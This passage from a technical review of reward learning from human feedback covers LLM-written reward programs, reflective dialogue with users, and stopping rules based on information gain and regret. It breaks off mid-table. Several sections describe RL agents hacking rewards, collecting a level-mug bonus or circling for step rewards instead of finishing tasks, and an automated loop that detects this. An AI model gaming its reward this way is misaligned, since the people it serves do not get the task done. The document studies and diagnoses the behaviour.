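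The robot trained on A delivers the coffee. The robot trained on B stops just short of the sofa and stands there holding the mug. Delivering the coffee would earn 10 + 10 + 5 = 25, but stopping there earns almost 30, with almost 10 for progress and 20 for keeping the mug level. The person picks B as the worst.

B differs from A in three ways, and "this was worse" doesn't identify which of them mattered. Any one of the changes, or any combination, could be at fault, which makes seven possibilities. Removing the bonus for a level mug is the only fix needed. If the model instead lowers the weight on progress back to 1, the robot still won't deliver the coffee, because delivery then earns 20 and stopping short earns almost 25.

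In a typical run of B, `level` adds up to 20 and `delivered` stays at zero, so the robot is earning its reward without finishing the task. ICPL includes this kind of term-by-term information for both examples.

Even a winning program can have faults that nobody notices. Yu and colleagues printed the humanoid programs that one volunteer chose. Three of the terms are supposed to penalise strong forces, extreme joint angles and large actions, but the code subtracts exp(−x/T), where x is the quantity to be penalised and T is a constant. This expression is largest when x is small, so the program penalises gentle movement instead. The winning programs from the first four rounds all contain this error. The weights on these terms are at most 0.02, so the effect on the humanoid's running was probably too small to see in a video.

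### Diagnosing a failed reward

Wang and colleagues treat a bad reward program as a bug to find and fix. One of their programs had the same problem as the coffee robot's. It gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles to collect it, completing the task only about 5% of the time. Another common fault was misunderstanding the environment's code, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions.

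Their loop uses automatic measurements and no human judge. After a short training run, it checks for two warning signs:

- If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the agent may be collecting reward without completing the task.
- If the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, the reward may be too weak to guide the agent.

The language model receives its previous program, the measurements and any warning, and then revises the program. It does this up to three times, or until the success rate reaches a target. Wang and colleagues compared this with less informative feedback on two tasks in a simulated grid world:

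| Feedback | Success with key and door | Success with key and corridor |
|---|---|---|
| None, first program only | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Measurements only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Measurements and a general list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Measurements, list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The second row is closest to a bare rejection, since the model was told how poor the results were but not why. This was little or no better than using its first program. Most of the improvement came with the general list, which is the same whatever the program did wrong. The specific warnings may have helped further, but the differences were too uncertain to tell.

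In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave three language models the list and a complete description of the environment's interface from the start. Revision then produced no statistically reliable improvement for any model on either task. Much of the apparent learning from failure may therefore be due to better initial instructions.

A wrong diagnosis can also make a good reward worse. The running and hopping tasks had no definition of success, so the loop recorded a success rate of zero and warned of reward hacking in every round. In response, the model removed useful terms from the reward. Replacing the faulty check stopped these warnings but did not reliably improve the results.

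### Accept or reject without an analysis

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, Marini and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly, in another field, what a proposer loses when it receives only the verdict. One language model proposes explanations for patterns in data, such as why some headlines attract more readers, and a second designs and runs statistical tests. The second model normally returns the size of the effect, how likely it would be to arise by chance, and suggestions for the next attempt. In one version, the first model received only "accept" or "reject".

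On news headlines, revising hypotheses with bare verdicts instead of a full analysis reduced prediction accuracy on new data from 65.2% to 60.4%, and the number of statistically significant hypotheses from 18 to 9. On fake-review detection, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 76.8%, and significant hypotheses from 16 to 8. Testing each hypothesis once, with no revision, gave accuracies of 59.1% on headlines and 74.5% on reviews, so bare verdicts provided only about a fifth of the accuracy gain that came from revising with a full analysis.

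In another of their examples, a collection of speeches from the US Congress, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" appeared to identify Republicans because members of the majority party say it more often and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. Once the test took the session into account, the phrase no longer predicted the party. If the first test had produced only an "accept", there would have been no reason to look further.

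This is only an analogy for learning from a person, because the verdicts came from statistical tests and the hypotheses were about data, not about what someone wants.

### Keeping the best program

Other recent loops focus more on preserving what works. Of these, only REvolve relies on human feedback during the search. It rates behaviour with Elo scores, according to *$R^2E$* (2026). In an Elo system, a loss lowers a candidate's rating but doesn't remove it, so a later win can make up for a mistaken judgement.

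The others use automatic scores:

- *EvoNav* (2026) designs rewards for robot navigation. A language model fixes weaknesses in individual programs, combines the strengths of different ones and adds some new programs for variety.
- *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) selects the best program in each round and keeps a table based on all earlier ones, including those that lost.
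- In *InterEvolve* (2026), a language model chooses the terms of the reward and a numerical search sets the constants. It compares each candidate with the current best in the same simulated situations. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, or sooner if the best program meets every criterion in a separate set of situations.
- Cardenoso and Caarls have language models invent the score from a description of the task. This saves people the work of defining it, but the score itself may not match what they want.

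Tuning a reward program's constants separately can sometimes fix the reward without identifying what was wrong with it. For the coffee robot, a numerical search could shrink the bonus for a level mug to almost nothing, only because programs with a smaller bonus lead to more deliveries.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, try to find the faulty term directly. They store each term as a separate module and assign it credit based on how relevant a language model judges it to be and how closely its value followed the agent's performance during training. This correlation can cause a sound term to lose credit along with the faulty one. If the coffee robot delivers less often as it learns to stop just short of the sofa, the bonus for a level mug will correctly lose credit, but the term for progress may lose credit too, because the robot was also getting closer to the sofa.

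In each round, MLREF tests three variants of its collection of modules and discards those that score too far below the best result so far. If none are left, it returns to the previous collection and shows the language model a record of the failed attempts. On 17 simulated tasks, split into two groups, its average score was 25% higher than the best competing method's in one group and 7% higher in the other, although it came first on only six tasks. Liu and colleagues credit the return to earlier modules for the system's steadier progress, but they did not test the system without this step.

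In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) asked a language model and a human expert to adjust the weights of a driving reward in a racing game. Both saw all the earlier weights and the resulting statistics, but no videos. With the model's weights, the car completed 12% of its laps at first and 80% after five revisions. The expert reached 94% after four revisions, then made one more change and fell to 26%, despite having seen the whole history. A rule that kept the best weights would have preserved the 94% result.

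None of these loops has a known convergence guarantee. The earlier mistake bounds rely on a limited set of hypotheses and a fixed rule for revising them, and a language model that writes programs freely provides neither. Wang and colleagues also state that their rewards need not follow the rule for potential shaping, so adding one can change which behaviour is optimal. Keeping the best program under a fixed and exact score ensures that the best score never falls, but not that it improves or that it measures what the person wants.

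## Letting the user decide when the reward is settled

Keeping the best reward program requires a standard for "best", which people can't supply while they are still working out what they want. Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA) treats questioning users as part of how they form a view, and lets them declare when that view is settled. Blair, Larson and Law introduced the method in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), revised in 2025 as *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. IRDA is meant for users with no technical training who want an agent to follow their own understanding of a value such as respect.

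### Two loops, two stopping rules

The main example is a small simulated farm. Four agents each own an orchard, which is one quarter of a 6 × 6 grid containing apples and garbage. The user watches one of the agents and judges whether it behaves respectfully. The first loop goes as follows:

1. From a pool of more than 1,000 trajectories, the system groups similar ones and shows the user a typical example from each group.
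2. The user writes one to three sentences on whether the agent was respectful and why.
3. A language model guesses which features the user relied on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard. It also suggests others, such as whether the agent stole apples or helped pick up garbage.
4. The user answers the guess and the suggestions. If this changes the user's view, the user can go back and explain the same trajectories again.

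The loop ends when the user confirms that their view is stable.

The second loop uses a separate pool of trajectories. For each one, a language model produces a probability p for "respectful" and q for "disrespectful", and the system calculates the uncertainty

U = 1 − |p − q|

If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, U is 0.9. If they are 0.97 and 0.03, U is 0.06. The system asks the user to explain the trajectory with the highest U, adds the answer to the model's prompt and recalculates U. It stops when the highest U falls below a threshold. The model can still be wrong at that point, because U measures only its confidence.

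The user therefore confirms their own view before the reward model is finished, and never has to approve the reward that the system builds from it.

### Earlier judgements stay in the prompt

The final reward model is a language model whose prompt contains a description of the environment, the whole conversation and the trajectory to judge. The reward is 1 if "respectful" is the more probable label and 0 otherwise. Because the prompt includes the complete trajectory, the model can apply rules about the order of events. For example, some participants cared whether the agent picked up garbage before it took an apple.

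Suppose a user first approves a trajectory because the agent stayed in its own orchard. The language model then asks about garbage, and the user decides that ignoring one's own garbage is disrespectful. On a second look, the user rejects the same trajectory. The prompt now contains both verdicts and the exchange in between. The first verdict is still useful because the user never withdrew the point about staying in the orchard. ICPL, by contrast, drops each bad example after one round. A Bayesian agent that assumed a fixed reward would keep both verdicts but treat one as an error.

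A language model can in principle work out from the conversation which parts of the user's earlier view still hold, but no rule makes it do so. The studies did not compare IRDA with a version that removed outdated judgements, so they don't show how often the classifier applied a rule the user had abandoned.

### Results with 30 users

Blair and colleagues tested IRDA on 30 people at the University of Waterloo. Twenty-one judged respect on the farm. The other nine judged dilemmas from the Moral Machine, in which a self-driving car must stay on course or swerve, and each choice has different victims. The conversations took 16 minutes on average for the farm and 18 for the car. Each person then labelled 50 scenarios, 20 of which served as the test.

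One baseline was a language model that had the user's explanations of examples but no reflective dialogue. The others were small neural networks trained on 30 labels per person, either separately for each person or on everyone's labels together.

| Reward model | Respect on the farm | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| IRDA | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network for each person | 59% | 79% |
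| Network for everyone | 48% | 77% |

The farm figures are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing scores 50%. IRDA did best there with only four examples per person. Participants had very different ideas of respect. They used 12 features between them, and only one pair used the same set, so pooling their labels was useless.

People agreed more about the car, and there IRDA scored lower than the networks, although it had only six examples per person. Networks that used images of the dilemmas instead of a list of their features also scored higher, at 67% and 77%. IRDA is better suited to personal values and short conversations than to questions where people largely agree and labels are plentiful.

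IRDA's advantage over the language model without reflection is harder to interpret. The dialogue gave IRDA more text about the user's reasons, which might have helped even if nobody's view had changed. According to the 2024 paper, the baseline also had only what users wrote before reflecting, while the test labels came afterwards. If the dialogue changed what a user meant by respect, the baseline was marked wrong for predicting the earlier view. In interviews, several participants said the system's suggestions had made them reconsider their definition, while others kept theirs.

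The studies hardly tested user-declared stopping. To save time, Blair and colleagues limited each person to one pass through each loop. Only seven of the 21 farm participants and one of the nine car participants chose to go over the first examples again. The researchers also did not train any agents with the finished rewards.

### Settled, satisfied or tired

Users who move on may have a settled view, but they may also think the result is good enough or simply want to finish. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, show how hard it is to tell these reasons apart. They asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case was difficult. The steadiest participants tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions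 went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or got tired and taken a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

Asking people whether they are sure doesn't show that the reward is settled either. An earlier kidney study by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, included a window that named the chosen patient and offered a button to go back. Participants used the button in fewer than 2% of trials. Yet over ten sessions, they gave a different answer from their usual one to the controversial cases 12–14% of the time. The window could catch accidental choices, but people torn between two patients could sincerely confirm a different one on different days.

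Sometimes the user may have no view to settle. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a person who rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

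People also can't settle their view of a feature they have never considered. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, such as its neckline and material. Everyone needed help with at least one feature. People could state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. This supports IRDA's practice of suggesting features before it asks whether the user's view is stable. It also means an early confirmation may cover only the features raised so far.

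Broad principles may last longer than judgements about single cases. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 92% of 530 people agreed that instructions they had written for an AI model about 22 months earlier still represented their preferences. But they were rereading their own words. A person can also keep the principle "be respectful" while changing their mind about what it requires on the farm.

People also tend to accept what they are told they chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people pick the better of two AI responses and then justify the choice. In 200 trials, Wu secretly presented the rejected response as their choice, and they missed the swap 91% of the time. Some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. Participants had little at stake and could no longer see both responses, so people may be more alert when the subject is their own values. Even so, a user's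 agreement with a language model's summary of their view is weak evidence that the summary is right.

### Judging the learned reward

Even a user whose view is settled may be unable to tell whether the system has learned it. IRDA's reward is a long prompt and a language model, so there is no formula to inspect. Formulas are not easy to judge either. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) reports a user study in which participants had to select reward functions that would improve an agent's policy. With only the functions, they succeeded 65% of the time on average, and 55% of them did no better than chance. The success rate rose to 93% when they also had a score for how well each function was aligned.

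Watching the agent can also mislead users. *Grounding Insight* (2026) reports that observers tend to treat visible success as proof of learning and to mistake exploration for a failure to learn. People overestimate how closely an AI system's choices match their own preferences, and the laboratory experiment in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found only limited evidence that experience corrects this.

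Helping to build the system may make the problem worse. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people refine language-model agents meant to represent their preferences about household energy. Most came to feel that their agent represented them well, but a separate survey found mixed agreement between the agents' answers and the participants'. The agents were also more decisive and more alike than the people. Fell argues that taking part can build trust while hiding such mismatches. The study is small and mostly qualitative, but its procedure closely resembles IRDA's, since participants corrected a description of themselves in conversation and then tested it.

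A system can help by showing the user what it has not yet learned. In Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni's *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), 30 people taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards and ended the session when they thought it knew the rule, but the session resumed if they were wrong. One version of the learner estimated what the teacher believed it knew and pointed out alternatives it had not ruled out. Its teachers then chose more informative cards. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), similar statements brought the learned reward closer to the right one, though the effects were small. However, the researchers in the card experiment could tell that a session had ended too early only because they knew the rule, and no one has a correct answer to check against when a system is learning what a particular user means by respect.

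### What to check before accepting a confirmation

The best argument for leaving the decision to the user is that a changed answer may be a considered change of mind, and only the user can say whether it is. More questions can also change the view they are meant to measure, as IRDA's suggestions did for some participants. A system that kept asking until the answers stopped changing might wear the user down or talk them into a different view.

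The argument justifies letting the user stop at any time, for any reason. It doesn't make the user an authority on whether the classifier matches their judgement, which the system can test. Before it treats a confirmation as evidence that the reward is right, a system could do four things:

- **Ask why the user is stopping.** "My view is settled", "this is good enough" and "I want to stop" can be separate buttons.
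- **Cover the important features.** The system can show an example of each one and accept "I don't know" as an answer. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, use a similar rule for software requirements. Their loop ends when it has covered every part of a plan, and users can answer "don't know" or "don't care". With GPT-5 and simulated users, the resulting documents met 67% of the users' hidden requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation.
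- **Repeat some questions.** The system can show earlier trajectories again, in a new order and without the user's first answers. A handful is not enough. If each repeat has a 14% chance of getting a different answer, six repeats will all match about 40% of the time, and it takes 20 to bring this below 5%.
- **Test the classifier on new trajectories.** The user should judge them before seeing the classifier's verdict. If respectful and disrespectful cases are equally common, a classifier that is right 68% of the time, like IRDA's on the farm, would match ten answers in a row only about 2% of the time.

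The last check is the most useful because it tests the reward itself. It also takes little time, because participants in the farm study labeled each trajectory in about 16 seconds, so ten more would add less than three minutes to a 16-minute conversation. As with Angluin's random checks, requiring every label to match would often reject a good classifier. The system should therefore count the mismatches and compare them with how often the user answered the repeated questions inconsistently, since no classifier can reliably predict answers that the user would not repeat.

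Passing all four checks doesn't rule out fatigue, because a tired user who has fallen back on one simple rule will apply it consistently. When a check fails, the system can show the user the conflicting judgements and ask which one to keep, or whether something relevant differed between the two cases. Keswani and colleagues also suggest pointing out these inconsistencies to people who prefer to weigh each case on its own. If the user still wants to stop, the system can treat the reward as provisional and return to the unresolved cases when they come up in use.

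## Stopping when a question costs more than it teaches

A user who ends a session has weighed the effort of another question against its likely benefit. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) had the robot make the same comparison in DemPref, a method in which it starts from human demonstrations and then asks the person to choose between trajectories. The robot asks the question with the highest information gain minus cost, both measured in bits, and stops once every question's cost exceeds its information gain.

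### Three questions for the rug robot

For a question with two options, A and B, the information gain is

I = h(p̄) − Σ P(r) × h(p_r)

Here p_r is the chance that a person with reward r picks A, and p̄ is the average of these chances over the posterior. The function h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 for a certainty to 1 for a fair coin toss. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the person's uncertainty when answering. The best questions are therefore ones the person can answer easily but whose answers the robot can't easily predict.

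After the person rejected the straight line across the rug, the robot with dirty wheels had a probability of 0.10 for "speed", 0.54 for "rug" and 0.36 for "dirt". Suppose the person still errs 10% of the time and picks at random if the options are identical.

| Question | Chance of the likelier answer | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line or detour, with clean wheels | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
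| Straight line or detour, with dirty wheels | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Two identical detours | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The question about clean wheels is useful because it separates "rug" from the other two hypotheses. The question about dirty wheels mostly repeats what the person has already answered. The robot can't predict which of two identical detours the person will choose, but it learns nothing from the answer. An older method called volume removal favours questions with equally likely answers, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that a choice between identical trajectories gets the best possible score under this method. In practice, volume removal tends to produce near-identical options, such as reaching for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Participants in their user studies found the questions chosen by information gain easier to answer.

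Suppose the robot can ask only these three questions, and asks one only if its expected gain exceeds 0.3 bits. It first asks about clean wheels, which has an expected gain of 0.53 bits, 0.23 above the threshold. If the person prefers the detour, the probability of "rug" rises to 91%, no remaining question has an expected gain above 0.19 bits, and the robot stops. If the person prefers the straight line, the expected gain from asking about dirty wheels is now 0.35 bits, so the robot asks that too.

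### Why stopping is optimal in expectation

The proof compares stopping now with asking any series of k further questions. Let Q* be the question with the highest net value now, and suppose this value is negative.

1. The total information from the series is the gain from its first question, plus the gain from the second given the first answer, and so on.
2. On average, no question gains more after other answers than it would if the robot asked it now. The total is therefore at most the sum of the questions' current gains.
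3. No question has a higher net value now than Q*.

Together these steps give

total gain − total cost ≤ k × [I(Q*) − c(Q*)] < 0

so every such series loses more than it gains. Conversely, if Q* has a net value of zero or more, asking it doesn't reduce the expected total.

The second step depends on diminishing information, a property called submodularity. In the example, the gain from the question about dirty wheels rose from 0.21 to 0.35 bits after one answer and fell to 0.05 after the other. The average gain fell to 0.19 bits, as the proof requires. But a robot that sees each answer before choosing the next question can gain more than the average by asking only when the gain is high.

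This leaves a gap in the theorem. Suppose the robot gives "speed" a probability of 90% and the other two hypotheses 5% each, the person never errs, and each question costs 0.5 bits. The question about dirty wheels would gain 0.47 bits and the one about clean wheels 0.29, so the robot stops under the rule. But it could ask about dirty wheels first, then ask about clean wheels only if the person prefers the detour, which has a 10% chance. The second question would then gain one bit. This plan has an expected gain of 0.57 bits and an expected cost of 0.55, so stopping is a mistake. The loss is tiny here, but it can be larger when questions have many options or differ in cost.

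The 2019 paper also claimed a guarantee for choosing questions one at a time by information gain. Bıyık and colleagues withdrew that claim in 2020, noting that information gain lacks the stronger form of submodularity required when each question depends on earlier answers. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) explains that such guarantees hold when the agent selects all its questions before seeing any answers. The 2020 paper kept the stopping theorem, but the proof covers only series of questions fixed in advance.

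Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, give a stopping rule that covers adaptive questioning. They prove that, for any given way of choosing experiments, it is optimal to stop exactly when stopping now is worth at least as much as the expected value of continuing, including all later decisions. The value of continuing is hard to compute, so they train a program to estimate it. Training can get stuck on stopping early, because a program that always stops produces no data on the value of later experiments. To prevent this, they force the program to continue at first and gradually let it choose when to stop.

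### Shared errors and changing costs

Diminishing information also requires the person's answers to be conditionally independent given the reward. Otherwise, two observations that are useless separately can be decisive together, as *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) shows with a logical example. Suppose there is an even chance that the person has mixed up the two answer buttons. The robot then learns nothing about the reward from a question about the rug, because either answer could mean either thing. A test question with a known answer would reveal whether the buttons are mixed up, but nothing about the reward. The robot could work out what the person meant about the rug from both answers together, but under the stopping rule it would ask neither question. It can avoid this by treating the mix-up as another unknown and counting information about it as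 a gain.

The proof also assumes that a question's cost doesn't fall later. It still holds if costs rise as the person gets tired. But if the first question about a new feature needs a long explanation and later ones don't, the robot may stop at the first even though the whole series would be worth its cost. Costs can also include the time spent waiting for a question. In one DemPref study, the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several participants complained about the wait.

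### When the model of the person is wrong

The robot computes information gain from its own model of how people answer, so an error in the model affects both the questions and the stopping point. Suppose the person in the rug example errs 30% of the time. A robot that used this error rate would expect only 0.12 bits from the question about clean wheels and would stop without asking it. A robot that assumes a 10% error rate expects 0.53 bits and asks. If the person prefers the detour, this robot becomes 91% sure of "rug" and stops, although the two answers justify only 63% confidence. Overestimating the person's accuracy can waste a question and leave the robot overconfident, while underestimating it leaves useful questions unasked.

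The robot can learn some parts of the model along with the reward. Bıyık and colleagues let people answer "about equal" and had the robot estimate the smallest difference each person notices. In simulations, the robot learned faster this way than with forced choices, even though it didn't know that threshold in advance. But no answer can reduce the robot's uncertainty about a feature that none of its hypotheses include, so the rule may end the questions while that part of the reward is still completely unknown.

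### Choosing the cost

Designers can measure how many seconds an answer takes, but they have to decide how many bits a second is worth. Bıyık and colleagues set this exchange rate by simulation. Their cost function had an adjustable constant, ε, and gave a discount to questions whose options differed mainly in one feature, which may be easier to interpret. They tuned ε as follows:

1. They simulated 100 users with random reward weights and tracked how well the learned weights aligned with the true ones.
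2. For each user, they found the first point at which alignment had stayed within a band of 0.02 for three questions in a row.
3. They recorded the ε that would make the best question's net value exactly zero at that point.
4. They averaged these values and tested the result on 100 new simulated users.

In all four test environments, which included a driving simulator and a robot arm, the rule stopped near the point where total information gain minus total cost was highest. The results were similar when every question had the same cost.

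This shows that a constant tuned on some users can work for others, at least when all of them answer as the model predicts. But the tuning needs the true weights, which nobody has for a real person. The experiment also measured success by the quantity the rule is designed to maximise, so it doesn't show that people would be satisfied with the resulting behaviour. The human participants in the 2019 study each answered a fixed 30 questions per task, half of them chosen by volume removal, so they didn't test the stopping rule.

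### Information that changes no decision

The question about clean wheels gains the most information, but it is useless if nobody ever washes the robot's wheels, because the detour is then the better route whatever the person answers. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that information gain treats every parameter of the reward as equally important, whether or not it affects behaviour. Their method lets the designer define what makes two rewards equivalent, for example that they rank trajectories in the same way. The robot then asks the question that should bring its plausible rewards closest to agreement by this measure. Once they all agree, further questions don't help, even if the parameters are still uncertain. In their experiments, this method improved reward learning for new settings by up to 85%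 over information gain.

A rule can also value a question directly by the decision it improves:

value = expected reward of the best action after the answer − expected reward of the best action now

Suppose the wheels will be washed, so the straight line is worth 1 more than the detour under "speed" and "dirt" but 1 less under "rug". The robot now prefers the detour. The person has a 47% chance of answering "straight line", in which case switching would gain 0.77 on average, so the question is worth 0.36 units of reward. If the wheels stay dirty, the question is worth nothing. The designer still has to set a cost for asking, but in units of reward, which are easier to relate to the task than bits.

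Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, applied this idea to a simulated car that asks its driver to choose between two actions during the trip. The car asks only if the value of the best question exceeds a threshold. In a study with 22 people, it asked 8.2 questions on average, compared with 10.3 for a method based on uncertainty. It also deviated from the driver's preferred speed by an average of 8%, compared with 15%. The uncertainty method often asked the same question several times in a row, which never happened with the threshold rule. Myers and colleagues chose the threshold to produce the number of questions they wanted, so it was closer to a limit on the number of questions than to a measure of the burden on the driver's attention.

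The formula in Myers and colleagues' paper takes the value of the best action under each hypothesis and then averages those values. If the robot updates by Bayes' rule, this gives every question a value of zero. To get the difference defined above, an implementation has to average each action's value over the hypotheses before picking the best action.

A decision rule avoids pointless questions but needs to look further ahead than an information rule. As *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) explains, it may take several observations to justify a change of action, so the value of information doesn't always diminish. With dirty wheels, for instance, suppose the straight line is worth 1 more than the detour under "speed" and 1 less otherwise. If the person chooses the straight line once, the probability of "speed" rises from 10% to 50%, which makes the two routes equally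 good, so a single question is worth nothing. A second such answer would raise the probability to 90% and make the robot switch. A plan to ask one question, and a second only if the first answer is "straight line", is worth 0.07. At 0.05 per question, its expected cost is 0.06, so the plan is worthwhile, but a robot that looks only one question ahead will never start it.

### VISTA and a threshold that was out of reach

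*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses survey answers to adapt a language model to a user's values. It keeps a posterior over a 32-number description of those values and picks the question expected to reveal the most about the user's answers to a separate set of target questions. A question that would refine the description without improving predictions of those target answers scores low. VISTA stops when the best remaining score falls below a fixed fraction of that user's first score, which avoids setting a cost in bits or reward. Xu and colleagues chose the fraction using other respondents.

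They tested this on existing answers to two surveys. The World Values Survey covers topics such as religion and politics, and PrimeX covers opinions and general beliefs about the world. They compared the method with a standard adaptive test, which places each person on a single scale and stops when the standard error of that position falls below 0.30. Both methods could ask at most ten questions. They measured gain as the improvement in prediction accuracy over using no personal answers, as a share of the improvement from using all of the person's answers.

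| Survey and method | Questions asked | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, VISTA | 8.1 of 131 | 93.5% |
| World Values Survey, adaptive test | 6.7 of 131 | 31.2% |
| PrimeX, VISTA | 25.4% of 33 | 62.5% |
| PrimeX, adaptive test | 9.6–10 of 33 | 58.3% |

On the World Values Survey, asking all ten questions would have improved VISTA's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The adaptive test's rule stopped the questions sooner, but at a much worse point. A small standard error means the estimate of a person's position on the scale is precise, but a single scale may still be a poor predictor of their other answers.

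The adaptive test's stopping rule never triggered on PrimeX, because it required a standard error of 0.30 and the median stayed above 0.6. If the standard error starts at 1, ten questions that reduce it to 0.61 provide about a sixth of the precision needed to reach 0.30. At that rate, reaching the threshold would take roughly 60 questions, and the survey had only 33. A rule like this has to fall back on an iteration limit, and the designer may not notice that every run ends there. Designers can catch this by checking in advance whether asking every question could bring the standard error down to the threshold.

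VISTA's relative threshold adapts to each user's first score, so it can end the questioning even when a questionnaire is not very informative. But it only detects that questions have become less useful than the first one. The 62.5% on PrimeX is a share of a small gain. In a separate test, knowing people's answers improved predictions by about two percentage points on PrimeX and six on the World Values Survey.

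The standard-error rule can work well when one scale describes people adequately. On a synthetic dataset of food preferences, it stopped after 10 of 20 comparisons, with 93.4% of the gain the adaptive test achieved using all 20. VISTA took 14.7 comparisons to reach 95.6% of its own full-budget gain. None of these experiments measured the burden on a person answering live, so they don't show whether the last few questions would have been worth the effort.

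### Asking about what demonstrations left open

A demonstration can replace many questions. In DemPref's driving simulation, one demonstration and 10 questions matched the alignment reached with 30 questions alone. On a simulated robot arm, however, the robot learned more slowly from three demonstrations than from one, because poor demonstrations concentrated its probabilities around the wrong reward.

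This kind of misplaced confidence can also make a robot stop asking questions too early. Suppose careless demonstrations have left it 95% sure, wrongly, that the person doesn't mind how close it comes. If the person answers incorrectly 10% of the time, the robot can expect to gain only 0.12 bits from a direct question about distance. If the question costs 0.3 bits, the robot would stop without asking. Had it started with even odds, the expected gain would be 0.53 bits and it would ask.

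Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, correct the robot's confidence before it asks any questions. For example, someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may reliably keep it away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. An earlier method of theirs detects neglected features from the variation in the demonstrations, and a language model identifies irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it inferred about distance from people, and assumes the apple hardly matters. Questions about distance from people then offer the most information gain, because most of the remaining uncertainty is there.

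In simulations, this earned 13.0% more reward than standard information gain after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. In a study with 12 people, both the corrected starting point and an explanation of which feature to consider improved the learned reward. The study gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. In the simulations, when the robot wrongly marked a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and started out worse.

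In simulations, Merker and colleagues found that asking too many questions can make a robot perform worse, though they don't propose a stopping rule. When the robot told the person to focus on a single neglected feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers kept increasing the weight on that feature without showing how to balance it against the others. With a stopping rule based on information about that one weight, the robot could keep asking while its behaviour got worse. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as each feature becomes clear, but they have not tested when to do so.

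## Patience compared with a bound on regret

In Merker and colleagues' simulations, a robot could keep gaining information while its behaviour got worse. A stopping rule can be based on behaviour rather than information gain. A patience rule stops once the policy has settled, while a regret rule stops once the policy is unlikely to be much worse than the best one. Trinh and colleagues compared the two directly in the published version of their study (2024).

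Their robot learns from demonstrations, most of which show only what the person would do in a single state. After each one, the robot finds the most probable reward and plans the best policy for it. It then applies one of three rules:

- Stop if the policy has stayed the same for p demonstrations in a row.
- Set aside every i-th demonstration, and stop if the policy matches the person's action in all of those.
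- Stop if a high-confidence upper bound on normalised regret is below a threshold.

The first two rules come from supervised learning, where people label examples instead of demonstrating actions. *Hitting the Target* (Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues, 2021) compares 13 stopping rules from that field and argues that none is best for every purpose, because the choice depends on what labels and errors cost. Suppose a label costs $1, an error costs $10 and the model will make 1,000 predictions. One more percentage point of accuracy then prevents 10 errors and saves $100, enough to pay for 100 labels.

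### From sampled rewards to a bound

The regret rule builds on Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They imagine a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients out of bed and asks for more demonstrations until it is confident that its policy is good enough. Trinh and colleagues' robot does the following after each demonstration:

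1. It draws N rewards from the posterior.
2. For each reward, it finds the best policy and calculates the normalised regret of its own policy.
3. It sorts the N results from lowest to highest.
4. It takes the result at position k as its bound, and stops if the bound is below the threshold.

The position is

k = Nα + z × √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up

where α is the share of the posterior that the bound should cover. The middle term corrects for the finite sample, since 100 draws may by chance include too few of the bad cases. For 95% confidence that the sample hasn't misled the robot, z is 1.645. With α = 0.95 and N = 100, the robot takes the 99th result instead of the 95th.

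Suppose the threshold is 0.3, on a scale where the best policy scores 0 and random action scores 1. The table shows how many of the 100 samples give each result.

| Normalised regret | After four demonstrations | After five |
|---|---|---|
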